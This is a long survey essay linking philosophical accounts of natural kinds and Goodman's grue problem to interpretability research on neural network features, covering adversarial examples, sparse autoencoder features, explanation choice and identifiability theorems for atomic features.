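Lewis wanted to distinguish green from grue in a way that did not depend on human language or perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that some properties are perfectly natural, meaning that no property is more natural than they are and that they suffice for a complete description of the world. He left the task of finding them largely to physics, with mass and charge as likely candidates. Other properties are more natural the shorter and simpler their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. If "charged" and "adjacent to" were both perfectly natural, then "adjacent to something charged" would be more natural than "adjacent to an uncharged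 thing that is adjacent to something charged".

On this view, a property's naturalness depends on the length of its shortest definition in a privileged language, whose basic words stand only for perfectly natural properties. The grue speaker's definitions can be as short as ours, but their length in the grue speaker's own language doesn't count. If the shortest definitions of green and blue in the privileged language had 50 symbols each, a definition of grue built from them would need 100, plus more to specify the date and the observation. The view also helps explain similarity. Any two objects share infinitely many properties, however different they are, so only shared natural properties can make them alike.

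Theodore Sider raised an influential worry about measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in the language of fundamental physics. Properties such as green may have no finite definition in that language. If so, green and grue both have infinitely long definitions and count as equally natural.

Gómez Sánchez shows that finite definitions can also cause trouble. Humans, chickens and octopuses may all feel pain, although a different physical state underlies it in each. A definition of pain in physical terms would then be a long list, such as "state 1 or state 2 or state 3". Deleting the octopus state makes the definition shorter and so, on Lewis's measure, makes the property more natural. But "pain, except in octopuses" is a worse category than pain because it supports fewer predictions and explains less.

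### Simplicity needs a language

A preference for simple theories can't identify the better quantities without a privileged language in which to state the theories. Gómez Sánchez illustrates this with an invented quantity, "schmass". An object's schmass is the same as its mass, except in a chosen set of merely possible worlds, where it is the square root of its mass. The two never differ in our world, so "force equals schmass times acceleration" is exactly as accurate as Newton's law, and it is just as short. Nothing in the two sentences shows that mass is the better quantity, so one has to look at how the words relate to something more basic.

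The philosopher Barry Loewer has proposed a way to determine which properties are natural, which Bhogal examines in detail in *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness*. It starts from Lewis's account of the laws of nature, on which the laws belong to the set of axioms that best combines simplicity with information about the world. Lewis allowed only axioms written in terms of perfectly natural properties. Loewer removes this restriction, so the best set of axioms determines both the laws and the natural properties, which are simply the properties that appear in those laws.

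An unrestricted contest has an absurd winner. Let F be a predicate that applies to everything in the actual world and nothing in any other possible world. The single axiom "everything is F" is as simple as an axiom can be, and it excludes every world but ours. Loewer answers that the axiom is not informative in a sense that matters to scientists, because they could not extract useful facts from it. Bhogal grants that such a notion of information may exist but asks which facts a good theory has to yield. It is a fact that grass is green and also a fact that grass is grue. Each true statement about a planet's acceleration has many true counterparts about grue-like versions of acceleration, which a theory in natural terms would predict badly.

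Loewer's remedy is to count only facts stated in the language of science. The contest still has some terms to exclude, since scientists also use terms, such as "measurement", that no fundamental law would mention. But the choice of language excludes most of the gerrymandered properties before the contest starts. Appealing to the judgement of an ideal scientist seems no better to Bhogal, because a scientist needs some understanding of naturalness to recognise a good explanation. Suppose P is the property a universe has if it began in one of the states that lead to a certain event. P guarantees the event but explains it very badly, seemingly because P is unnatural.

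Gómez Sánchez keeps Lewis's fundamental properties but defines a natural property as one that appears in a law. A law here is any generalisation that captures a real pattern and supports prediction and explanation, so "Spinach is iron-rich" may count even though it has exceptions. This definition risks circularity, because grue could also appear in laws if grue-like laws were allowed. Gómez Sánchez therefore selects laws in rounds. Each round compares sets of axioms on accuracy, information and simplicity, with penalties for long axioms and for predicates with long definitions. In the first round, definitions can use only fundamental terms. Each later round adds the predicates from the laws selected in the previous round, along with a term for "law from an earlier round".

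The extra vocabulary allows short definitions of properties that take many physical forms. Suppose one kind of neural activity underlies hunger in humans and another underlies it in Martians, and laws from earlier rounds connect both to low energy stores and a desire to eat. "Hungry" can then be defined as "in some state that plays this role in those laws", however many species there are, and "Hungry predators take higher risks while hunting" can be added as a law. Green can be defined in the same way, by how things reflect light. The shortest definition of grue would presumably contain the definitions of both green and blue, so laws about green are chosen over laws about grue.

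This account handles pain better than Lewis's measure does, but its result is less certain. Gómez Sánchez offers a plausible conjecture, which she has not proved, that simple systems of laws tend to favour green emeralds over grue ones. Applying the method perfectly also requires knowing in advance which properties are fundamental, and nobody knows this. Simplicity still depends on a starting language, and on this account the basic terms of that language name the fundamental properties.

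### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a natural property occupies a convex region of a space in which each dimension is a way for things to differ, such as hue or temperature, and similar things lie close together. A region is convex if, for any two points in it, every point between them is also in it. Defining "between" requires only a measure of dissimilarity, d. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines y as lying between x and z if d(x, z) = d(x, y) + d(y, z).

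We can describe each emerald by two coordinates, the wavelength of light it mainly reflects and the date when someone first observes it. For simplicity, we can count wavelengths of 500 to 550 nanometres as green and 450 to 500 as blue. Green is then a single convex band across all dates. Grue consists of the green band before t and the blue band after it.

The grue region is not convex, because a point on the line between two grue emeralds can fall outside it. One grue emerald reflects light at 530 nanometres, and someone first observes it five years before t. Another reflects light at 470 nanometres, and nobody observes it until 25 years after t. A third of the way from the first to the second is an emerald that reflects light at 510 nanometres and that someone first observes five years after t. Because this emerald is green and first observed after t, it is bleen and not grue.

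But suppose a grue speaker chooses the coordinates of the space. Emeralds observed before t keep their wavelength w in nanometres as their coordinate, while later ones get 1,000 − w. A blue emerald at 470 nanometres observed after t then has the coordinate 530, which puts it among the green ones observed before t. Grue now forms one band across all dates, while green splits into two. Grue is as geometrically well-formed in this space as green is in ours, so to prefer our space we need a prior reason to think that an early green emerald resembles a late green one more than a late blue one.

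Lewis's theory may give the wrong distances if we measure how dissimilar two things are by adding up the naturalness of every property that one has and the other lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three triangles, the first with sides of 1, 1 and 1 metre, the second with sides of 1, 1 and 1.01 metres, and the third with sides of 1, 1 and 1.1 metres. Only the first has the very natural property of being equilateral, and no property that natural distinguishes the second from the third. The sum may therefore make the first two triangles less alike than the last two, although the first two have almost the same shape.

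Scorzato applies convexity more narrowly, to the margin of error of a measurement. A single thermometer reading may be 20 ± 1 degrees, but it can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Scorzato assumes that, in general, one direct measurement gives a central value inside a convex region of possible values. If someone examines an emerald at almost exactly t, with a small uncertainty about both the colour and the time, the margin of error is one box in terms of green and blue, but it splits in two in terms of grue and bleen, because the observer can't tell whether t has passed.

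Scorzato argues that an instrument built to detect grue directly, as a defender of grue might propose, would have a drawback however it was designed. If its margin of error is wide enough to cover both boxes, its readings are less accurate than ours. If its stated margin covers just one box, it overstates its precision. A detector whose margin is both convex and precise would need new laws of electrodynamics and at least one new measurable quantity. The grue theorist would also have to keep the ordinary quantities to describe objects that stay green.

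The theory of grue emeralds is thus either less accurate or longer. Scorzato makes "longer" exact by defining a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation. Equivalent formulations must have the same logical content and predict the same measurements with the same precision. The second condition rules out shortening a theory to Ξ = 0, because in general nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex margin of error.

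In Scorzato's account, the choice of language depends on what instruments can do, which is a firmer basis than habit. Some choice remains, because each theory names its own basic measurable quantities, and Scorzato calls the line between direct and derived measurements "largely conventional". Convexity alone is too strict a test for quantities such as the wave function of a quark, which nobody can measure and for which any choice of distance would be arbitrary, and it is also too lenient, because a crude rule with a long list of exceptions can be written entirely in convex terms. Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose between theories, and does not guarantee that the theories they choose will keep working.

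### Shared causes and the aims of inquiry

White may be a fairly natural property, but many philosophers, following John Stuart Mill, deny that white things such as snow, salt and swans form a natural kind, because they have nothing else important in common. Members of a kind such as gold or the orangutan share many properties, so someone who knows a few facts about a specimen can predict many more.

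Older theories held that a natural kind has an essence, a structure that every member has and that causes the rest of its typical properties. The atomic structure of oxygen is the standard example. Species don't fit this pattern well, since their members vary and the variation is part of how they evolve. Richard Boyd therefore proposed that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Brigandt explains in *Natural Kinds and Concepts* that most members of such a kind have most of the properties in the cluster, but no single property has to be common to all of them. The kind does need some causal mechanism that keeps the properties together. In a species, that mechanism is largely interbreeding and common descent.

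A cluster of properties is real rather than coincidental when a mechanism explains why the properties occur together. If every coin in a drawer happens to be both silver and Danish, that is no reason to expect the next coin added to be both. The chemistry of emeralds, however, explains why they are green, while no known mechanism connects an emerald's colour with the date someone first looks at it.

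Boyd's account treats a natural kind as a cluster of properties, but somebody has to decide which properties to count. Emeralds are green and hard, but they are also grue, "green or made of cheese", and so on without end, so one could make almost any group look like a rich cluster. The account therefore seems to need some properties to count as natural already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a definition that makes this requirement explicit. Under that definition, a kind is very natural if several fairly natural properties pick it out and the laws of nature make those properties tend to occur together.

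Brigandt raises a different objection, that counting properties can miss what makes a kind useful. Coins, cheques and electronic bank balances share no structure, but economists have generalisations about money, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Predators differ in anatomy and behaviour, yet ecologists can describe how their numbers rise and fall with those of their prey. These generalisations concern relations between things rather than their internal makeup.

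One response is to drop every condition except success in prediction. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero defends the view that a kind's naturalness is just its degree of projectibility. This lets money and predators count as natural kinds, but it gives up an explanation that many people wanted. Gold's being a natural kind can no longer explain why inductions about gold succeed, because its naturalness is just how well those inductions succeed.

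Brigandt proposes instead to ask what scientists want to infer and explain with a kind, and how well the grouping serves those purposes. This account is pragmatist because it judges a category partly by the aims of the inquiry. A biologist who studies flight may group a bat's wing with a dragonfly's, while one who studies descent groups it with a dolphin's flipper and a human arm, which derive from the same structure in a common ancestor. Neither grouping is correct for all purposes, but whether the inferences succeed still depends on the world.

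If purposes matter this much, it may be too easy to find a purpose for any category. A dealer with an order for grue stones has a use for "grue". Magnus calls this "the menace of triviality" in *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*. A partial answer is to require that a kind support conclusions beyond those that follow from its definition, a condition that Gómez Sánchez takes from Jerry Fodor. "Legal text or marmalade" does poorly on this condition, because knowing that a text belongs to the category tells us little about what else it contains. Grue is harder to dismiss because every grue stone examined so far is green, so until t "grue" supports the same successful predictions about examined stones as "green" does.

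The criteria call for different evidence, and each takes something for granted:

| Criterion | Evidence that a category is natural | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | People have often used it in predictions | The history of a language |
| Similarity | Members seem alike to untrained people, or alike by the standards of a mature science | A sense or theory of similarity |
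| Simple definition | It has a short definition in terms of perfectly natural properties | A list of those properties |
| Place in laws | It appears in the simplest accurate and informative set of generalisations | Fundamental properties, or a language for the data |
| Homeostatic cluster | Many properties occur together, and a mechanism explains why | Which properties to count |
| Convexity | Whatever lies between two members is also a member | The dimensions and distances of the space |
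| Direct measurement | One reading gives a precise, unbroken margin of error | Which quantities are directly measurable |
| Bare projectibility | Patterns in known members hold for new ones | Which patterns to test |
| Usefulness to inquiry | It supports the inferences and explanations that investigators want | The aims of the inquiry |

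## Philosophical arguments about the categories networks form

Arguments about the categories that neural networks form often confuse whether a category is unfamiliar to people with whether it is gerrymandered. People can easily learn what "grue" means, but the category is gerrymandered, so it is a poor guide to emeralds that nobody has examined yet. An unfamiliar category can still be a good one. Many birds see colours that humans cannot, and plumage that looks plain and dark to us may carry markings that explain why a mating display works.

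### Adversarial examples and artefacts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it. In the best-known case, a change too small for people to notice made an image classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. The same altered images often fooled other networks too, and even led them to give the same wrong labels. This counted against researchers' first suspicion, which was that networks were responding to accidents of their own training sets.

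Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. They altered photographs until a network misclassified them, relabelled each with the wrong answer, and trained a new network on only these. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the resulting network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained patterns that do help to predict what is in a picture. When the researchers instead removed such patterns from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

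In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that these results raise Goodman's riddle again. The patterns that fool image classifiers are predictive, but the evolved sense of similarity that Quine appealed to ignores them. Buckner points out that Quine never ruled out such patterns.

Unlike grue, these patterns have already succeeded on new cases. But the test photographs often come from the same sources as the training photographs, so a pattern produced by one brand of camera would pass the test but fail on photographs from another brand.

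Buckner's main proposal is that a useful pattern may be an artefact, which carries information but gets its form from the method of processing, rather than random noise or a real feature of the world. For example, we can work out where the sun was from a lens flare, though nobody at the scene would have seen the flare. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps between −1 and 1, but it overshoots to about 1.18 next to each jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not much lower. The overshoot shows where the jump is, even though the sum gives the wrong value for the signal there.

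Feature absorption in SAEs probably produces artefacts of this kind, such as the feature for words starting with S except "short".

Buckner suggests identifying an artefact by looking for its cause. Engineers traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to a setting in the generating network, and could then reduce them by changing the design. One can also check whether very different methods find the same pattern, since it is then unlikely that any single method created it. This check works only if the methods differ in whatever respect would produce the artefact, and Buckner concedes that we may not know what that is. For example, two SAEs with different random starting points but the same penalty could easily share an artefact.

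Intervention can give stronger evidence. Networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole molecule. If chemists could use such a pattern to produce a fold of their choice, the pattern would be hard to dismiss as an artefact. Buckner thinks requiring this of every real pattern would be too strict, because researchers in some sciences cannot intervene on what they study.

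### Non-human concepts and single neurons

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, but children now learn it. Whether a concept is human therefore depends on people's use of it, and a non-human concept may or may not be gerrymandered. Freiesleben gives the example of the texture typical of sweaters, which may be an excellent sign of a sweater even though people rely on other features.

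Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Parts of a trained network often work well in a new network with a different task, which would not happen if they had learned only accidental features of the first dataset. Concept activation vectors suggest that some human concepts affect the output, and adversarial examples suggest that some non-human ones do too. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. If the patterns behind adversarial examples turned out to fail on photographs from new sources, his speculation would look much less likely.

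He is more sceptical of the claim that individual neurons represent concepts. On his account, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies (coactivation) and if removing or changing it takes away or changes what the concept contributes to the prediction (functional role). Much of the evidence for coactivation comes from Bau and colleagues (2017), who compared the region of an image where a unit was most active with the region that people had marked as, say, a dog. They divided the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered, and counted a score above 0.04 as a match. Two regions of 100 pixels each would match if they shared only 8 pixels, because 8/192 is just above 0.04. Even so, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane".

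Freiesleben also objects that the best examples shown scored only 0.3. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since two regions of equal size score 0.3 when they share nearly half their pixels. His evidence about functional role is stronger. In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on the related class by only about 8% on average, although by 50% in one extreme case.

However, a small loss does not prove that a unit was unimportant. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that when researchers remove one component, later components can partly compensate. Freiesleben says he would be convinced by a network whose individual units coactivate with human concepts, and in which removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction. Most of his evidence does not apply to SAE features, because they are directions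 rather than neurons, but they would have to meet the same two conditions.

### Functional concept proxies

Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that even the term "concept" overstates what networks learn. He proposes that they develop functional concept proxies. Such a proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept throughout some set of tasks, but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set.

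One of Boge's examples comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, then reweighted the data to remove information about the particle's mass. In one of two simulated theories, the network's performance fell to chance level. In the other, it did so only after the researchers also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered. Something in the network evidently played the role of the concept of mass. Boge finds it implausible that this was the concept itself, because the network had no concepts of particles, scattering or decay to connect it to.

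Boge finds further evidence in a network that generates pictures of rooms and landscapes. When Bau and colleagues (2018) switched off the units they had matched with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Other units produced grey-violet smudges in bedrooms. Nobody who had the concept of a bed would link it to such smudges, so he concludes that the network had learned only which pixels tend to occur together.

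Boge considers it contrived to reply that the network has concepts, but alien ones. If a wanted man got past a police officer by putting on a little make-up, Boge argues, we would doubt the officer's faculties before concluding that the officer had alien concepts. But the comparison relies on a change that we can see and know to be irrelevant. A bird might reject a mate over a smear of ultraviolet paint that no human could see, and that would not make the bird's category any less sound. Sensitivity to changes that humans cannot perceive is good evidence that a category is unfamiliar, but much weaker evidence that it is arbitrary.

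A proxy may correspond to a familiar concept such as mass, or to one that nobody has yet. Boge calls the second possibility the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Unlike the horse, the network would be succeeding for a good reason, but its users would lack the concept needed to understand why. SciNet, a small network, illustrates the difficulty. Iten and colleagues trained it to predict a pendulum's position from earlier positions, passing the information through three units. One unit tracked the damping constant, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could interpret the units easily because they already knew which two constants to compare them with.

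Showing that something is only a proxy for a concept requires a task in which the concept would help and the proxy fails. The claim that it is only a proxy is weaker if the same internal unit keeps working across different tasks, contexts and kinds of input. Boge himself expected that networks that handle several kinds of input would make it easier to defend talk of concepts.

### Features as understanding, and the strong feature hypothesis

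*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic researchers found in 2024 by using an SAE on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in different languages and on pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also be active on these inputs, so the researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the feature's strongest activity. When they then amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, for example by naming it as the most calorific food at McDonald's.

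Beckmann and Queloz hold that forming such a feature is a basic kind of understanding, which consists in connecting the many ways one thing can appear. Training keeps a distinction only if it helps predict the next word, and they compare this to the pragmatist idea that one tests a concept by its consequences. They accept that not every feature will match a human concept. Training could also preserve a gerrymandered category if it improved predictions on the training text.

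One weakness of the amplification result is that researchers usually have to push a feature beyond any level it would normally reach to get a noticeable effect, as Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. The evidence would be more convincing if removing the feature at its ordinary level made the model confuse the Golden Gate Bridge with other bridges. If the feature failed on new descriptions of the bridge, that would count against the claim that the model had unified them.

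The strong feature hypothesis combines two claims. The first, known as the strong linear representation hypothesis, is that the network represents every concept as a direction. The second is that each direction has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a sufficiently long list of features would describe the whole model, and one could check the model for danger by reading the list.

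One reason to doubt this is that it isn't clear what would count as a single simple concept, since "dog" can be one concept or a collection of breeds. Another is that a direction might have a clear job without standing for anything in the text. For example, a model might repeat some internal calculation and use one direction to count the repetitions. Someone who looked only at the passages where this direction was active, without understanding the calculation, might find no pattern and call the category gerrymandered.

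A more basic objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of positions. The program records the move but need not record the reason in any single place. If a language model's dangerous tendencies similarly came from many small habits, a complete list of its features might not include them.

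None of this refutes Beckmann and Queloz, who need only some good features, not a complete set. The strong hypothesis requires a list of features that predicts almost everything the model will do on new inputs. A capability that no combination of features could explain would be evidence against it, although a defender could always say that the search had missed some. Finding millions more features would settle little, because a large enough dictionary can give every activation its own feature.

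### Are features the parts of meanings?

Holism about meaning is the view that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view. They represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together, and two quite different spaces can capture the same meanings if each word has the same neighbours in both. SAE features suggest a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" is built from parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

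An SAE rebuilds every activation by adding features together, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this does not prove the rival picture right. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, some strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a shared stock of them, but a strip would not be part of a word's meaning.

The features themselves don't look much like basic parts either. For the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, one SAE had four main features, for forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", first-person contexts and verbs involving the body. Grindrod chose this as an unusually clean example, and even here the "grow" feature contributes most. A random sample of features from Gemma-2-2B included ones for air conditioning systems, roofing materials and aviation regulations.

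Enlarging an SAE's dictionary can make its features less basic. A small SAE might have five features, for circles, squares, red, blue and green, while a larger one replaces them with six combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square", so that only one has to be active at a time. "Red circle" is narrow but not gerrymandered, unlike a category left over from absorption, such as women's names except "Lily", which is gerrymandered even though it is familiar.

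Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same web of similarities as words, rather than being more basic than words. This shows that SAE features are compatible with holism, but not that they support it. The argument also requires that one can count the meaningful features. Infinitely many directions lie between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning systems, and a web with separate nodes could not include them all. Grindrod relies on the intuition that most of these directions mean nothing, with possible exceptions for matters of degree such as "tall". One could test this by steering a model along the directions in between. The rival view, that features are more basic than words, would gain support if a modest set of features appeared in SAEs of every size and combined to give the meanings of words.

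### Choosing between explanations

Two research groups can study the same network and reach incompatible explanations of how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case involving a network trained on an algorithmic task. They propose choosing between such explanations by their explanatory virtues, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, unification (connecting many observations) and fruitfulness (success on data that were unavailable when the explanation was devised).

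They also want explanations to be hard to vary, so that no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. The invented feature that is active on 1,000 legal passages and 40 marmalade recipes, out of 10,000 passages, shows how this works. The description "legal text" has to treat the 40 recipes as random errors among 9,000 other passages, which costs about 370 bits of accuracy. Suppose there are no other marmalade recipes in the sample. Adding " or marmalade" to the description then removes the errors, and at 8 bits per character it adds only 104 bits of complexity. The longer description wins.

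This is the right result if the aim is to describe when the feature is active, but it doesn't make "legal text or marmalade" a natural category. New passages could still show that the description is wrong, for example if the feature stayed inactive on the next 20 marmalade recipes.

The calculation also depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and length depends on a background theory, so Goodman's problem about the choice of language arises again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that simplicity needs a clearer definition, and find that current methods often neglect it. Their claim that the virtues point towards the truth can be tested in networks whose mechanisms are known in advance, where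 explanations with more of the virtues should be correct more often.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition and would judge each candidate by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that a model's internal computations amount to an ideal explanation of its behaviour. An explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own, so matching the outputs is not enough.

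The companion paper also conjectures that people can understand whatever algorithms a network learns when it generalises well. Finding concepts in a network that people do not yet have would not refute this, because people can learn new concepts, as they did with "smartphone". A more serious counterexample would be a feature that predicted well everywhere but people could not learn to understand, however much help they had.

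Hu and colleagues concentrate on the steps between a finding and a claim about mechanism. They recommend that researchers treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a separate hypothesis, then establish whether the network uses the information in that unit and what the unit does. An intervention that changes behaviour may not show what the unit does. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region stops the song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The brief silencing also disrupts other circuits, so its effect doesn't reveal what the region does.

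A good test includes predictions about what should stay the same as well as what should change. If two rival accounts of what a unit does both pass every such test, the procedure gives no basis for choosing between them.

Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism found in a model is only a hypothesis about the world outside it. A pattern that helps a network predict how proteins fold may reflect chemistry or the way researchers collected the data, and determining which requires new measurements of proteins.

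## Proofs about when features are unique

Researchers can sometimes prove in advance whether a set of features in a network is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the features. If the set is not identifiable, they cannot establish which version is correct by collecting more data or improving the training.

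### A round cloud and two lines

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so each activation is a point on a plane, and each neuron's value is an independent draw from the same bell curve centered at zero. The points then form a round cloud. We might take the two neurons' axes as the features, but if we rotate both axes by 30 degrees, or by any other angle, the new coordinates are also independent draws from that bell curve. We therefore can't recover the original axes from the points, however many we collect.

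Suppose instead that each input has exactly one of two features, "French" with the direction (1, 0) or "tennis" with the direction (0.6, 0.8). French activations such as (2, 0) and (5, 0) lie on one line through the origin, and tennis activations such as (1.2, 1.6) and (3, 4) lie on another. If each activation must be a multiple of a single direction, only these two directions fit. We could still list tennis first, or double a direction's length and halve the feature's strengths, but neither change matters.

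Uniqueness here depends on both the data and the requirement that each point be described by one direction. Without that requirement, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also describe every point. For example, (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. A proof that features are unique therefore needs both an assumption about the activations and a restriction on the allowed descriptions.

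### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend the two-line case to many thousands of features, several of which can be active at once. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis:

f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the activation for an input x, the columns of A are M directions of length 1, and z(x) lists the strength of every feature. No strength is negative and at most K are above zero, so z(x) is called a K-sparse code. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the active features might include tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory.

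M can be much larger than the number of neurons, in which case the directions have to overlap. The theory requires that no combination of 2K or fewer directions cancels out or nearly cancels out. Each activation then has only one K-sparse code, because the difference between two codes for the same activation would give a combination of at most 2K directions that cancels out.

The last condition, richness, is that every set of K features must occur together at freely varying strengths. If K = 2 and tennis were exactly twice as strong as England in every text with both features, all these activations would lie on one line, and a single merged direction could describe them. Richness rules this out by requiring that no finite number of such lines (or, for larger K, of flat spaces with fewer than K dimensions) contain all the activations for a given set of features.

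Theorem 1 compares A with any rival dictionary that meets the same condition on overlaps and describes every activation exactly:

- No rival can describe every input with fewer than K active features.
- A rival with M features that never uses more than K at once has the same directions as A, perhaps in another order.
- A rival with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them for some input.

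For example, if M is 100,000 and K is 20, a dictionary with 99,999 features must use at least 40 of them for some input. Earlier theorems established the second result, for dictionaries of exactly the same size and sparsity. The comparison with smaller dictionaries is new and is why Peng and colleagues call the features atomic.

The proof uses a matching argument. Suppose a rival dictionary always uses fewer than 2K features per input. Each atom has a short description in the rival dictionary, so we can list the rival directions it uses. Any group of up to 2K atoms uses at least as many rival directions as it has atoms, because the atoms point in independent directions. Any group of up to K atoms can occur together in one input, so it uses at most 2K − 1 rival directions. These two facts are enough to pair every atom with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least M features.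 The researchers first proved restricted versions of the paper's theorems, then AI produced the final proofs, and the proof checker Lean has verified the results.

### Smaller dictionaries and hierarchies

In practice an SAE may have far fewer features than there are atoms, and it reconstructs activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues explain why even a small dictionary often should not fill up with mixtures of atoms. In their example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until this person needs to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is then as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and some descriptions are longer. If sidewalk is the direction (1, 0) and tree is (0, 1), then "sidewalktree" is (1, 1), and a lone tree is (1, 1) + (−1, 0).

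Theorem 2, the recovery principle, makes this precise. Let p be the share of inputs in which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m features recovers the atom if

p ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that some learned direction is close to the atom's direction and that the learned feature is active on nearly the same inputs. The dictionary must allow K active features, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible. The data must also separate the atoms, so that whenever one is active there is some minimum chance that any given other one is not. If trees only ever appeared beside sidewalks, nothing would favour the two separate words.

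The main step of the proof shows that if a dictionary accurately reconstructs inputs containing a certain set of K atoms, then some set of K learned directions spans nearly the same space as those atoms. When K = 2, each of these spaces is a plane. The atoms for tennis and England might span one plane, and the atoms for tennis and championships another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for tennis.

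The theorem predicts that larger dictionaries recover more atoms, starting with the most common, but it guarantees little about any particular SAE. If the atoms' frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. The constant C is a bigger problem, because with K = 32 the choices made in the proof put it above 10^3000. The condition can then hold only if the atoms left out almost never occur. Peng and colleagues describe the guarantee as fairly weak, and in their simulations SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

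Theorem 3 covers hierarchies, in which a broad feature is active whenever a narrower one is. This breaks the separation condition, since "dog" never occurs without "animal". Peng and colleagues prove that, for families of one parent feature and two child features, a large enough dictionary still recovers which inputs each feature is active on.

A dictionary can identify which inputs each feature is active on without recovering the features' directions. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and "dog" has the direction (0, 1) and strength 1, so the activation is (2, 1). We get the same activation if "animal" has strength 3 and the direction for "dog" is (−1, 1). Each feature is active on the same inputs in both versions, but the two directions for "dog" are 45 degrees apart. Someone who compared only directions might conclude that two dictionaries had found different features.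 Steering with the two "dog" directions would also give different results, because adding the second one also removes some of "animal".

Peng and colleagues also sketch an explanation of why a broad feature can disappear as a dictionary grows and then return. Suppose a dictionary has to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat". With room for one feature, it uses a blend that is active on all pets. With room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature is active on all pets. With room for three, each concept can have its own feature. If this is right, some of the gerrymandered features that absorption produces should disappear in larger SAEs, provided they allow enough features to be active at once.

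### Assumptions that a real network may break

The equation f(x) = Az(x) has no remainder term, but even an SAE with 16 million features lost a good deal of the information in GPT-4's activations. The missing part could consist of rarer atoms, as the theory would suggest, or of something that is not a sum of directions, and we can't tell which from the theorems.

Richness is also an idealisation. Some features exclude each other, such as "entirely in French" and "entirely in Finnish", so not every set of K can occur. No finite collection of inputs can satisfy the condition as stated either, because a finite number of lines can always cover a finite number of points. A large finite collection would be enough for the proof, but the argument as it stands needs more inputs for each set of atoms than there are ways to choose the active features in the rival dictionary. There are about 4 × 10^81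 ways to choose 20 features out of 100,000.

The recovery principle assumes that the researcher has set K correctly, but nobody knows the right value. If K is too small, merged features such as "sidewalktree" again have an advantage because they shorten descriptions. A feature that is active on every input, such as one for the length of the text, violates the separation condition because no other feature occurs without it.

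The theorems also allow any method of calculating the codes, however complicated, while a standard SAE multiplies the activation by an encoder matrix and applies a threshold. Reading the codes linearly takes more neurons than unrestricted methods do, and Garg and colleagues proved that adding an offset and a threshold does not reduce the number much. A layer could therefore have a unique set of atoms that a standard SAE encoder cannot read accurately.

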